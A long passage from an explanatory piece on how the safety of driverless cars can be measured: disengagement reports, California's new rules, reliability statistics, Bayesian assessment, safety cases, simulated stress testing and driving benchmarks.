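| Crashes | 1 | 5 |
| Share of disengagements that end in a crash | 0.5% | 5% |

Miles per disengagement have doubled, which would look like progress in an annual report, but the crash rate has risen fivefold. This could happen in practice because, as Zhao and colleagues describe, drivers pay less attention as the software improves and become slower to believe that the car needs them. Better software would offset some of the danger, but the disengagement rate doesn't measure how much. Companies may also be tempted to improve the rate instead of safety.

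### What the California records showed

Few disengagements in the real records led to crashes. Song and colleagues report that 0.8% did so in Banerjee's study of data from 2014 to 2016, and one in 178, or just over 0.5%, in a study by Favarò and colleagues that also included 2017.

Low figures like these could mean that most takeovers were unnecessary, or that the drivers were very good at preventing crashes. In the first year of the example above, 0.5% of disengagements ended in a crash, yet about a quarter of them prevented one. A fleet whose drivers took over 200 times for no good reason and had one unlucky crash would have the same 0.5%. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone, and the reports did not contain that. (Operators who abort a weapon's attack leave the same question open.)

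Song and colleagues also examined 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until just before the crash or until the driver took over. Only 24% of them involved a disengagement, and in 68% of those cases the next event was a collision. Because the sample contains only crashes, the 68% figure does not measure the risk that follows a typical disengagement.

The other 76% weaken the case for counting takeovers more. In 62% of all the crashes, one vehicle ran into the back of another, and the most typical sequence was a collision after the automated car had stopped. A driver has little reason to take over a stationary car, so the disengagement count is of little use for predicting the most common kind of crash.

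The records were more useful for finding out what went wrong. Boggs and colleagues traced 89% of the disengagements they studied to problems in the system: 35% to planning, 26% to hardware or software, 21% to perception and 7% to control. These figures are hard to compare with those from other studies, because the DMV did not set standard categories and each group of researchers made up its own. Another study found that months with many disengagements started by the system also had many started by the driver. Perhaps software and drivers were responding to the same difficulties, but both counts also rise when a company drives more miles.

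### Forecasting from the trend

If disengagements become rarer as testing goes on, extending the trend might predict when a car will be safe enough. Software engineers make this kind of prediction with reliability growth models. Testers find a fault, programmers fix it, and the next fault usually takes longer to appear. The models fit a curve to these lengthening gaps.

In one simple version, the expected number of failures in the first *m* miles is

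*N*(*m*) = *a m*ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. If *b* is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, which equals *b* × *N*(*m*) / *m*. Take a fleet with 1,000 disengagements in its first million miles and a *b* of 0.5. Its current rate is one per 2,000 miles, and the model predicts one per 4,000 miles by the time it has driven 4 million.

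Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagements and used the errors in earlier forecasts to correct later ones. The corrected forecasts predicted disengagements well, and the researchers recommend the method for planning road tests.

They reject it as a way to decide whether a car is safe, partly because the forecasts have all the problems of the count. They also object that even with a perfect count of dangerous failures, a trend over many software updates does not show that each update was an improvement, and the safety of the cars now on the road depends on the latest one. Suppose that after 4 million miles, an update triples the failure rate of the fleet above. The model will keep predicting one disengagement per 4,000 miles until disengagements start to arrive early. Because they are so common, the error should show up within perhaps 10,000 miles.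 If the model were predicting serious crashes, the error would take far longer to show up, and people would be hurt in the meantime.

Showing that every update makes dangerous failures rarer would answer this objection, but Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has found a way to do so and that it may not be feasible. They suggest that growth models might supply the prior belief for a Bayesian calculation. A company would first have to remove the spurious takeovers from its logs and add the dangerous moments that everyone missed. It would also have to show that the model's predictions made with 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

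### Why the regulator gave up the count

The California DMV's draft rules of April 2025 still included disengagement reports, but the department removed them after consulting the public and the industry. According to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), the companies opposed any expansion of the reports and saw no connection between disengagements and safety. They said they relied on more direct indicators, such as crash rates compared with a human benchmark.

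The California DMV largely agreed. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), it accepts that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and says it no longer considers them the most meaningful measure of safety. When it published the last full year's figures, it had also warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

The California DMV justified dropping the measure partly by saying that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. But the old rule covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Companies may have reported more than the rule required, since a driver can rarely be sure that a takeover was unnecessary. If so, the department could have tried a clearer definition before dropping the measure.

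Crash records, the companies' preferred alternative, also work worst at the stage where disengagements were most useful. A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing in light vehicles at each phase before it can move to the next (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). At the San Francisco human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have a 71% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. A car with three times that crash rate would still have a 37% chance, so a clean record over 50,000 miles does little to distinguish the two.

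### Do the new measures avoid the old problems?

California adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026 and gave companies 120 days after the rules took effect to begin reporting the new data. The California State Assembly sets out the definitions.

| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
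| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 miles per hour or more | Testing only |
| Mileage | Miles driven | Testing and deployment |

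Companies must also submit their federal crash reports for both testing and deployment. With these reports and the mileage, the DMV could calculate a crash rate for every company operating in California, which the federal data do not allow for most of them. This is a clear improvement, although monthly totals will not show how many miles were driven on difficult streets.

The system-failure measure excludes many unnecessary takeovers from the count, but it may also exclude some of the most important ones. For example, a driver might take over because the learned software has misjudged a cyclist with high confidence and is steering towards them, even though every component is working. The old rule clearly covered this case, because the takeover was needed for safety. Under the new rule, a company has to decide whether a bad decision by working software is a malfunction. The definition includes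 degraded performance, so a strict reading would cover the case, but a company that reads it narrowly will report fewer failures. The timing of takeovers can still affect the count, since a problem may clear up if the driver waits.

Counting immobilisations does not require a safety driver, and the measure covers cars in paid service. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of immobilisations only from social media and news reports. But the definition excludes stops that end when the car drives on by itself, even if a remote assistant advised it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and city dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. The Assembly's briefing says that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of these stops might not count. A company could also lower its total by letting remote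 assistants try for longer before it sends someone, while the car blocks the street. This is another form of the late-takeover problem. Companies must report how long each immobilised car was stopped, which helps, but only for stops that meet the definition.

Hard braking is the most objective of the new safety measures, because sensors can record it without anyone judging whether an intervention was necessary. It can reveal real faults. Cruise recalled its software after federal investigators looked into complaints that its cars braked inappropriately and were hit by other vehicles. But a low count is not necessarily good, because braking hard for a child in the road is correct, and a car that fails to see the child will not record an event. Companies warned the DMV that counting harmless or even correct manoeuvres would mislead the public, and the department limited the measure to faster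 roads in response. It also dropped a requirement to explain the cause of each event, so the reports will give the type of object that triggered the braking but may not show whether the car was right to brake.

### Replaying a takeover

A company can replay takeovers in a simulator as well as count them. The car's logs record what its sensors detected and what the software was planning when the driver intervened. Engineers can recreate that moment, leave the software in control and see whether the car recovers or crashes. For the hypothetical test fleet, an accurate replay would find about 50 crashes in each year, so the company would see that its software had not improved, despite the apparent doubling in performance. It could also run each new version of the software through the same situations before releasing it.

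Companies already use road data this way to some extent. Song and colleagues note that Waymo uses data from field testing to develop difficult scenarios for simulators and closed tracks. An outsider would need the logs, the software and the simulator to check the results, so replays suit a company's own engineering better than they suit public comparisons.

A replay's accuracy also depends on how well it simulates other road users. Once the simulated car departs from what the real car did, engineers must guess how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted. The further the simulation runs beyond the takeover, the more the result depends on that guess. Because the method starts from takeovers, it cannot find dangerous moments that neither the car nor the driver detected.

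## The view that a road record cannot certify conditions not yet met

Crash rates, takeover counts and replays are all based on situations a car has already met. Many reliability statisticians and safety engineers doubt that such evidence can, on its own, justify trusting a complex machine in situations it has not met. They were making this argument about aircraft long before commercial robotaxis existed.

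The usual target for critical equipment on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They accept that software might be that reliable, but argue that nobody could know this without using it for a very long time.

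### Why testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini assume that the tests resemble real use, that the software fails at a constant average rate, and that the assessor knows nothing about it except the test results. If the software then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first, which is over 100,000 years.

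A bridge engineer can account for conditions a bridge has not yet met by loading it with twice the weight it will normally carry. Software has no comparable safety margin, because it usually fails from a particular combination of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assume a constant chance of failure per input, treat the software as a black box, and calculate how long testers would wait to see a single failure if the software failed once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

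Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

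Engineers could also write several versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails when two of them fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. If a shared weakness makes two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system fails over 300 times as often, yet a year of continuous testing would have a 92% chance of missing the weakness. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The same problem affects a driverless car with a separate safety monitor, since fog that causes errors in the main software may also cause errors in the monitor.

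These results weaken claims about cars less than claims about aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. A large fleet can drive enough miles to test whether its cars match that rate, and can test injury rates much sooner. But some developers aim for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. Showing this with the 3/*n* bound would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 130 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo now drives.

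In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate varies with the system and the available evidence, and they reject the idea that they had set a fixed one. They note that cheap computing now allows far more simulated testing, but the assessor must then trust the simulator and the method for judging whether each result was correct.

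### What an extrapolated rate takes for granted

Anyone who uses a past crash rate to predict a future one assumes that the software will stay the same, that the cars will meet the same mix of conditions, and that failures are independent of one another.

Waymo's trouble with school buses casts doubt on the first assumption. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes reports from at least two states that Waymo robotaxis drove past buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A recall in December 2025 did not fully solve the problem, and by Koopman's count two fixes have failed. Outsiders do not know whether the cars had always done this or began in the autumn of 2025. If the behavior was new, Koopman argues, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. If it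 was old, Waymo's cars drove millions of miles before the company either noticed the problem or acted on it.

Even an update meant to improve safety can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time, so the operating record has to start over.

Expanding to a new city breaks the assumption that driving conditions stay the same, because the new city changes their mix and may add conditions the cars have never met. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to compare the "stress" of two environments well enough to use the failure rate in one to predict the rate in the other. For cars, reweighting the road record can account for a different mix, but only of conditions they have already met.

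Independence is the easiest of the three assumptions to overlook. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that it can be reasonable when a system acts rarely and returns to a fresh state between uses. An emergency shutdown system may meet those conditions, but a fleet of cars running the same software through the same storm does not. The 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made in the San Francisco power cut had largely one cause, and counting them as independent evidence would make the resulting rate look far more certain than it is. The same holds for successes, so 100,000 uneventful miles in one snowstorm are much weaker evidence about driving in snow than 100,000 uneventful miles spread over fifty storms.

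### Starting from a stated belief

If testing alone cannot provide enough confidence, the rest has to come from what the assessor knew beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the lowest death rate they consider possible and how confident they are that the car meets its engineering goal. Many complete priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

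The 69 million death-free miles mentioned earlier come from an example in which the goal is a death rate *g* of 1.09 per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate *h*. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at *g*, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the other 10% just above *h*, because a car barely worse than human drivers is the hardest unsafe car to detect. It puts nothing between *g* and *h*, because a car with a rate in that range would be safe enough and would add to the assessor's confidence.

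The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough. Every mile without a death favours the safer possibility slightly, and *n* such miles multiply the odds by e^((*h* − *g*)*n*). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. This gives

*n* = ln(2.11) / (*h* − *g*) ≈ 69 million miles.

The table compares this with other starting beliefs, using the same formula.

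| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Starting odds | Factor needed to reach 19 to 1 | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.11 | 69 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million |

An assessor who starts undecided needs almost as many miles as the 275 million in the classical calculation. An assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 200 million fewer, because prior belief takes the place of that driving.

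Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could come from verifying the car's simpler safety subsystems, or from the record of similar systems. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an assessor who starts out ignorant and sees *n* successes in *n* comparable projects should give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding. Reaching 90% therefore takes eight comparable systems that all met the goal, but no driverless car has yet driven far enough to show that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In two of Waymo's three fatal collisions, human drivers ran into the back of an empty Waymo, so it is also doubtful that good design could make a car a hundred times safer while most other drivers are human.

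If one death occurs, the assessor who began at 90% needs about 1.6 billion miles, while the classical method needs 435 million. This is because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% on almost perfect cars, and a single death is strong evidence against a car being that safe. The result also depends on how safe a car the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set that limit at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, but with a limit of one in 10¹¹ miles, the requirement falls to about 710 million. The method prevents unwarranted optimism only if the assessor's stated beliefs are sound, and the belief about this limit would be very hard to check.

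The records must also be detailed enough to show how a system failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

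### When the car or the city changes

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a software update or a move to a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to satisfy the assessor who began 90% confident. The assessor must then say how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
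|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At its present mileage, Waymo would take about five weeks to drive 19 million miles and about ten months to drive 170 million. The same figures apply to a move to a new city if we are confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car.

The old miles help less than one might expect because they cannot rule out that the update made a good car worse. In the 80% case, the least favourable prior gives a 20% chance that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. A clean record for the old version raises that probability, because an almost perfect car is the most likely to produce one. Beyond a certain point, more miles on the old version therefore increase the number needed on the new one.

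This is a worst case, and a company could fairly say that most updates change little. But it would need evidence of that before releasing the update, and crash data from the old version cannot provide it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* summarises a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release cars in stages. A small fleet limits the harm while confidence is low, and its record then justifies a larger one. This seems a sensible way to handle updates and new cities, though the first few cars still carry passengers before anyone knows the failure rate.

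### Weighting small regions by expected use

Another approach tries to estimate failure in each condition directly. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "stop sign" to images. The method uses the same weighted average that links a car's overall failure rate to its rate in each condition, but it divides the conditions much more finely.

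One method divides all possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. It estimates how often real use will produce an input in each cell by smoothing a set of collected examples. It then feeds random inputs from each cell to the classifier and measures how often the classifier gets the label wrong. The overall chance of a wrong label is the sum of each cell's error rate multiplied by its expected share of use.

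In a simple demonstration with pairs of numbers as inputs and 62,500 cells, the estimated chance of error was 0.49%. Weighting every cell equally would have given 0.30%, which is too low because errors clustered near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also common. Images have far too many cells to test them all, so the researchers compressed each image to a few features and tested a random sample of regions. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a small wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs.

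Setting the weights requires knowing what conditions the system will meet in future use, which nobody knows for an open road. Dong and colleagues assume that the collected examples represent future use, but they admit that this may not hold in practice. If the examples contain no flooded streets, the method gives floods almost no weight, so floods barely affect the estimate even if the classifier fails on every flooded street.

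Cells with no examples cause a further difficulty, because nobody has recorded the right label for them. Dong and colleagues take a majority vote of the classifier's own answers and treat the winner as correct. A classifier that consistently mistakes an unfamiliar barrier for open road would then get a perfect score for that cell. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest paying people to label such cases, but someone first has to suspect that those cases exist.

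They expect the task to be easier for driverless cars, which have produced a great deal of road data, and they suggest updating the weights during operation. Updating should work for gradual changes in traffic, but it cannot provide the weights for a city where the cars have not yet driven.

### Better than the average driver

The school-bus incidents also raise the question of whether a low average crash rate would be enough even if everyone trusted it. Nobody had been hurt when Koopman wrote, so the incidents had not raised Waymo's injury rate. Koopman estimates, from a rough calculation, that Waymo's cars broke the rule against passing stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo says its cars were already better than human drivers at following it. Koopman argues that a person who drove past stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their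 licence, and that regulators should not wait for a robotaxi to kill a child before they restrict the service.

A reader commented on the article that human drivers break traffic rules all the time. If robotaxis are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations, the reader asked, isn't that a trade worth making for many fewer deaths and injuries?

The reply is a good argument against banning robotaxis but a much weaker one for leaving this fault in place, because Waymo could have kept most of the safety benefit without it. The Austin school district asked the company to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman notes that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used tracking apps to steer them away from buses. A low average justifies accepting a known danger only if removing the danger would make driving less safe overall, and Waymo would have to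 show that.

### Safety cases

Safety engineers usually want a company to argue in advance that its system can handle each serious hazard, and to submit that argument, called a safety case, for scrutiny. In work commissioned by the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems. The templates begin with a broad claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", and break it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. They cover the safety requirements, the analysis of hazards, the sensors, the safety monitors and later changes to the system.

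A company might claim that its car stops whenever a school bus is loading children. The claim holds only if the car recognises the bus in rain and at dusk, the planning software distinguishes a stop sign on a bus from one on a post, and every update preserves both abilities. Each of these narrower claims needs its own evidence, perhaps from a test track or recorded encounters with buses.

Reviewers then look for what Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters, specific reasons to doubt a claim or its support. One defeater might be that all the recordings come from one city, where the buses have the same lights. The company has to answer with new evidence or narrow the claim by keeping its cars away from buses elsewhere. Reviewers can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. A safety case can therefore address a condition before the cars meet it, provided that somebody thinks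 of it.

It also provides prior beliefs for conservative Bayesian inference. A well-supported case for the safety monitor could justify high prior confidence, and a good argument about an update could justify believing that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Critics reply that all this rests on judgement. The company chooses the claims and gathers most of the evidence, and it wants permission to operate, so it has an incentive to write a persuasive document. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves list personal bias and overlooked hazards as sources of doubt. They also say that methods for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves are still being researched, so reviewers usually have to decide whether the remaining doubts matter. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the same case and have no agreed calculation to settle it.

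The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is thin. Dong and colleagues report that European safety engineers have used them for decades and that British law requires them for nuclear power. This shows that safety cases are practical, but not how many accidents they have prevented. In the 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers have collected little hard evidence that recommended safety practices work. For example, nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program later turns out to be false. Users of IEC 61508, a widely used international standard for safety-related electronics, could not agree on how reliable a system is if its makers have followed the recommended practices. Testing cannot easily supply the missing evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard itself describes ultra-high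 reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases new software, yet its cars drove past stopped school buses and two fixes failed. This shows that a company can complete a safety case and still miss a serious hazard, or wrongly believe that it has fixed one. It does not show that safety cases are useless, because nobody knows how many other faults the process caught.

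A regulator could learn more by requiring each safety case to predict how often specific failures will happen, and then having someone outside the company count them. Austin's school buses, for example, carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, which is largely why most of the reports of robotaxis doing this came from there. In Atlanta, the reports depended on bystanders who happened to see it.

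## The view that failures must be searched for

A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Advocates of stress testing want computers to help find others. They usually run driving software in a simulator, vary the traffic, the roads or the sensor readings, and look for crashes. This can expose, without hurting anyone, a fault that might take years to appear on the road and then kill someone. Engineers can also repeat the same scenario exactly after they change the software.

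Waiting for failures also takes longer as cars improve. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) point out that a safer car has fewer dangerous moments for its software to learn from. In training data for driving, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. Existing methods for training on unbalanced data can usually handle only ratios below a thousand to one.

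### What it costs to wait

Running random traffic in a simulator removes the danger but not the wait. If each run fails with probability *p*, the estimate from *N* runs has a relative standard error (the typical size of its chance error, as a share of the true value) of

√[(1 − *p*) / (*Np*)].

For a failure that happens once in a million runs, reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. That is close to the 96 failures that Kalra and Paddock require, because a relative standard error of 10% corresponds to a 95% interval of about 20% either way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, uses the same standard-error formula to show that a one-in-a-billion event would take about 100 billion runs.

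*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) simulated a car and one other vehicle approaching an intersection. In the hardest of its four scenarios, 707.2 million random runs produced 1,028 failures, or 1.45 per million. The four scenarios together took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster, even though the simulator was simple and the researchers had set the sensor noise high enough to get a reasonable number of failures. A more realistic simulator that took ten seconds per run would need 224 years to complete the hardest scenario's runs one at a time.

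### Importance sampling

Testers can shorten the wait by making dangerous situations more common than they really are and then correcting for it. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a situation *x* in normal use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the harsher test. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. After *n* test runs,

failure probability ≈ (1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*₁)*p*(*x*₁)/*q*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)*p*(*x*ₙ)/*q*(*x*ₙ)].

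Suppose that in normal traffic another driver cuts in dangerously in one run in 100,000, and that the car being tested crashes in a tenth of these runs and never otherwise. The car's true crash probability is one in a million per run. If the tester makes cut-ins happen in one run in ten, 10,000 runs will produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Cut-ins are 10,000 times as common as in normal traffic, so the tester counts each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 runs, which gives the correct probability of one in a million, with the precision of 100 million ordinary runs.

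This works only if every situation in which the car could fail in normal use has some chance of appearing in the harsher test. If the car also crashes in fog and the test contains no fog, the estimate will be too low, and no one will be able to tell from the results. If the test contains too little fog, a fog crash will turn up very rarely but carry an enormous weight, so the estimate will jump when one occurs.

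Long drives are even harder, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio for every time step. If the tester doubles the chance of an aggressive move at each step, a run with 20 such moves has a weight of about one in a million, while other runs have far larger weights. A few runs can then largely determine the result. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that existing methods do not scale to long tasks, and propose one that adapts its test distribution as it runs.

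In the best-known attempt to solve this for driving, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control when the cars around the test car do something dangerous. Most of the time, these cars behave like the human drivers in large driving datasets. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability set by the network. Because the traffic differs from normal at only a few steps, most of the ratios in the product stay at or near 1.

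Training a network to cause crashes is difficult because nearly all simulated driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the uneventful steps. In one experiment they kept only 0.7% of all steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, which it had failed to do when trained on all the data.

In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in normal traffic and once in 310 in the harsher traffic. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in normal traffic and 91,000 in the harsher traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was smaller, about 940 times. The same harsher traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining, so testers might not have to start again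 for each new version.

Feng and colleagues then put a real car, running open-source driving software, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that normal traffic would have required over 20 million tests on each. Nobody could run that many track tests to confirm the figure, so confidence in it has to come from the mathematics and the simulations.

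### Looking for the likeliest failure

An engineer who wants to fix a car may care less about its overall failure probability than about how it is most likely to fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed a way to search for the most likely failures. They explain that it is almost always possible to find some failure, since an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for you to avoid it. A useful search therefore has to find failures that are also fairly probable.

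At each time step, a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as errors in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of speed. A probability model gives the likelihood of each choice, and the product of these is the likelihood of the whole path. The algorithm earns a reward for reaching a failure and loses some of it for every unlikely step. Over many runs, it learns which choices lead to more likely failures. For example, one path to a crash might need a single one-in-a-million swerve, while another needs three sensor errors in a row, each with a one-in-20 chance. The second path has a probability of one in 8,000, which makes it 125 times as likely as the first.

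The algorithm can work without access to the internals of the driving software, and one version needs only control of the simulator's random number generator. Lee and colleagues used the algorithm on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, and reported the most likely near-collisions to the system's developers.

They also built a version that runs an old and a new system side by side and looks for situations in which only the new one fails. This could reveal a fault in a software update before its release, although failing to find a fault doesn't prove that the update has none.

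*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and reported that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search Lee and colleagues had used, with less computation. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reported that the search tended to return crashes the car could not have avoided and to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. They found a wider variety of failures by building knowledge of driving into the reward. Variety matters because the most likely path may account for little of the total risk; for example, a thousand other paths, each a tenth as likely, would together cause a hundred times as many crashes.

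Recent work tries to generate that whole range of failures. The 2025 intersection study used its thousands of random failures as a reference for diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new examples that resemble their training data. A good model should produce different kinds of crash in roughly the proportions in which they really occur. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses such models to make a car's planning more robust. Checking the diffusion models still took about 800 million ordinary simulations.

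### How far performance falls in new conditions

Researchers can also make a car's surroundings unfamiliar and measure how much worse it drives. The most informative benchmarks are closed-loop, meaning that the software's steering and braking determine what its cameras show next. The most widely used one, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of situation, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns in the CARLA simulator (*BLUE*, 2026). Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) object in *Fail2Drive* that developers usually train their models on the same kinds of situation, so a high score may reflect memorization.

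Their own benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that standard CARLA training does not cover, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian or hay bales blocking the road. Any consistent difference in performance must then come from the change. The benchmark includes 17 new kinds of situation, and its rules forbid training on them.

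| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven learned models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested averaged about 63% success on familiar routes and 48% on changed ones, an average relative drop of 22.8%. Scores on familiar routes predicted scores on changed ones only imperfectly. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned model on familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on changed ones, and SimLingo dropped from second place to fourth. The rule-based program receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, and the researchers had extended it to handle the new situations, so its score shows that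 the routes are solvable but not that hand-written rules generalise better.

The size of the drop depended on what had changed. For the four strongest models, a combined measure of success rate and driving score fell by 7% when the cars had to brake for something that looked unusual, by 34% when they had to steer around it, and by 54% when they needed an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to avoid traffic cones rather than obstacles in general. Its score at a construction site fell from perfect to zero when the cones were removed, even though the simulator gave it the exact positions of the objects.

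Not every model does badly in new surroundings. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that two driving policies got much worse in unseen scenes, while larger pretrained ones drove about as well as before. Better training also helps. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trained a model on situations that its own driving had led to, and the model's success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. The model stopped at blocked roads where SimLingo often drove into the obstacle.

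General-purpose models can also do some driving. In *DrivingBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has probably had little training on driving, completed a course in a real Toyota Corolla. The best attempt took 4 minutes 44 seconds, while a human would need well under a minute.

A benchmark stops measuring unfamiliar conditions once developers have used it to revise their system. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a layer of driving skills and controllers to existing models and revised it after studying its runs on Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive. They held out a third benchmark, Longest6, on which the layer raised one model's driving score from 25 to 52 out of 100 and SimLingo's from 22 to 47. These held-out scores are the ones to trust, and they show large improvements but still leave a lot of room for failure.

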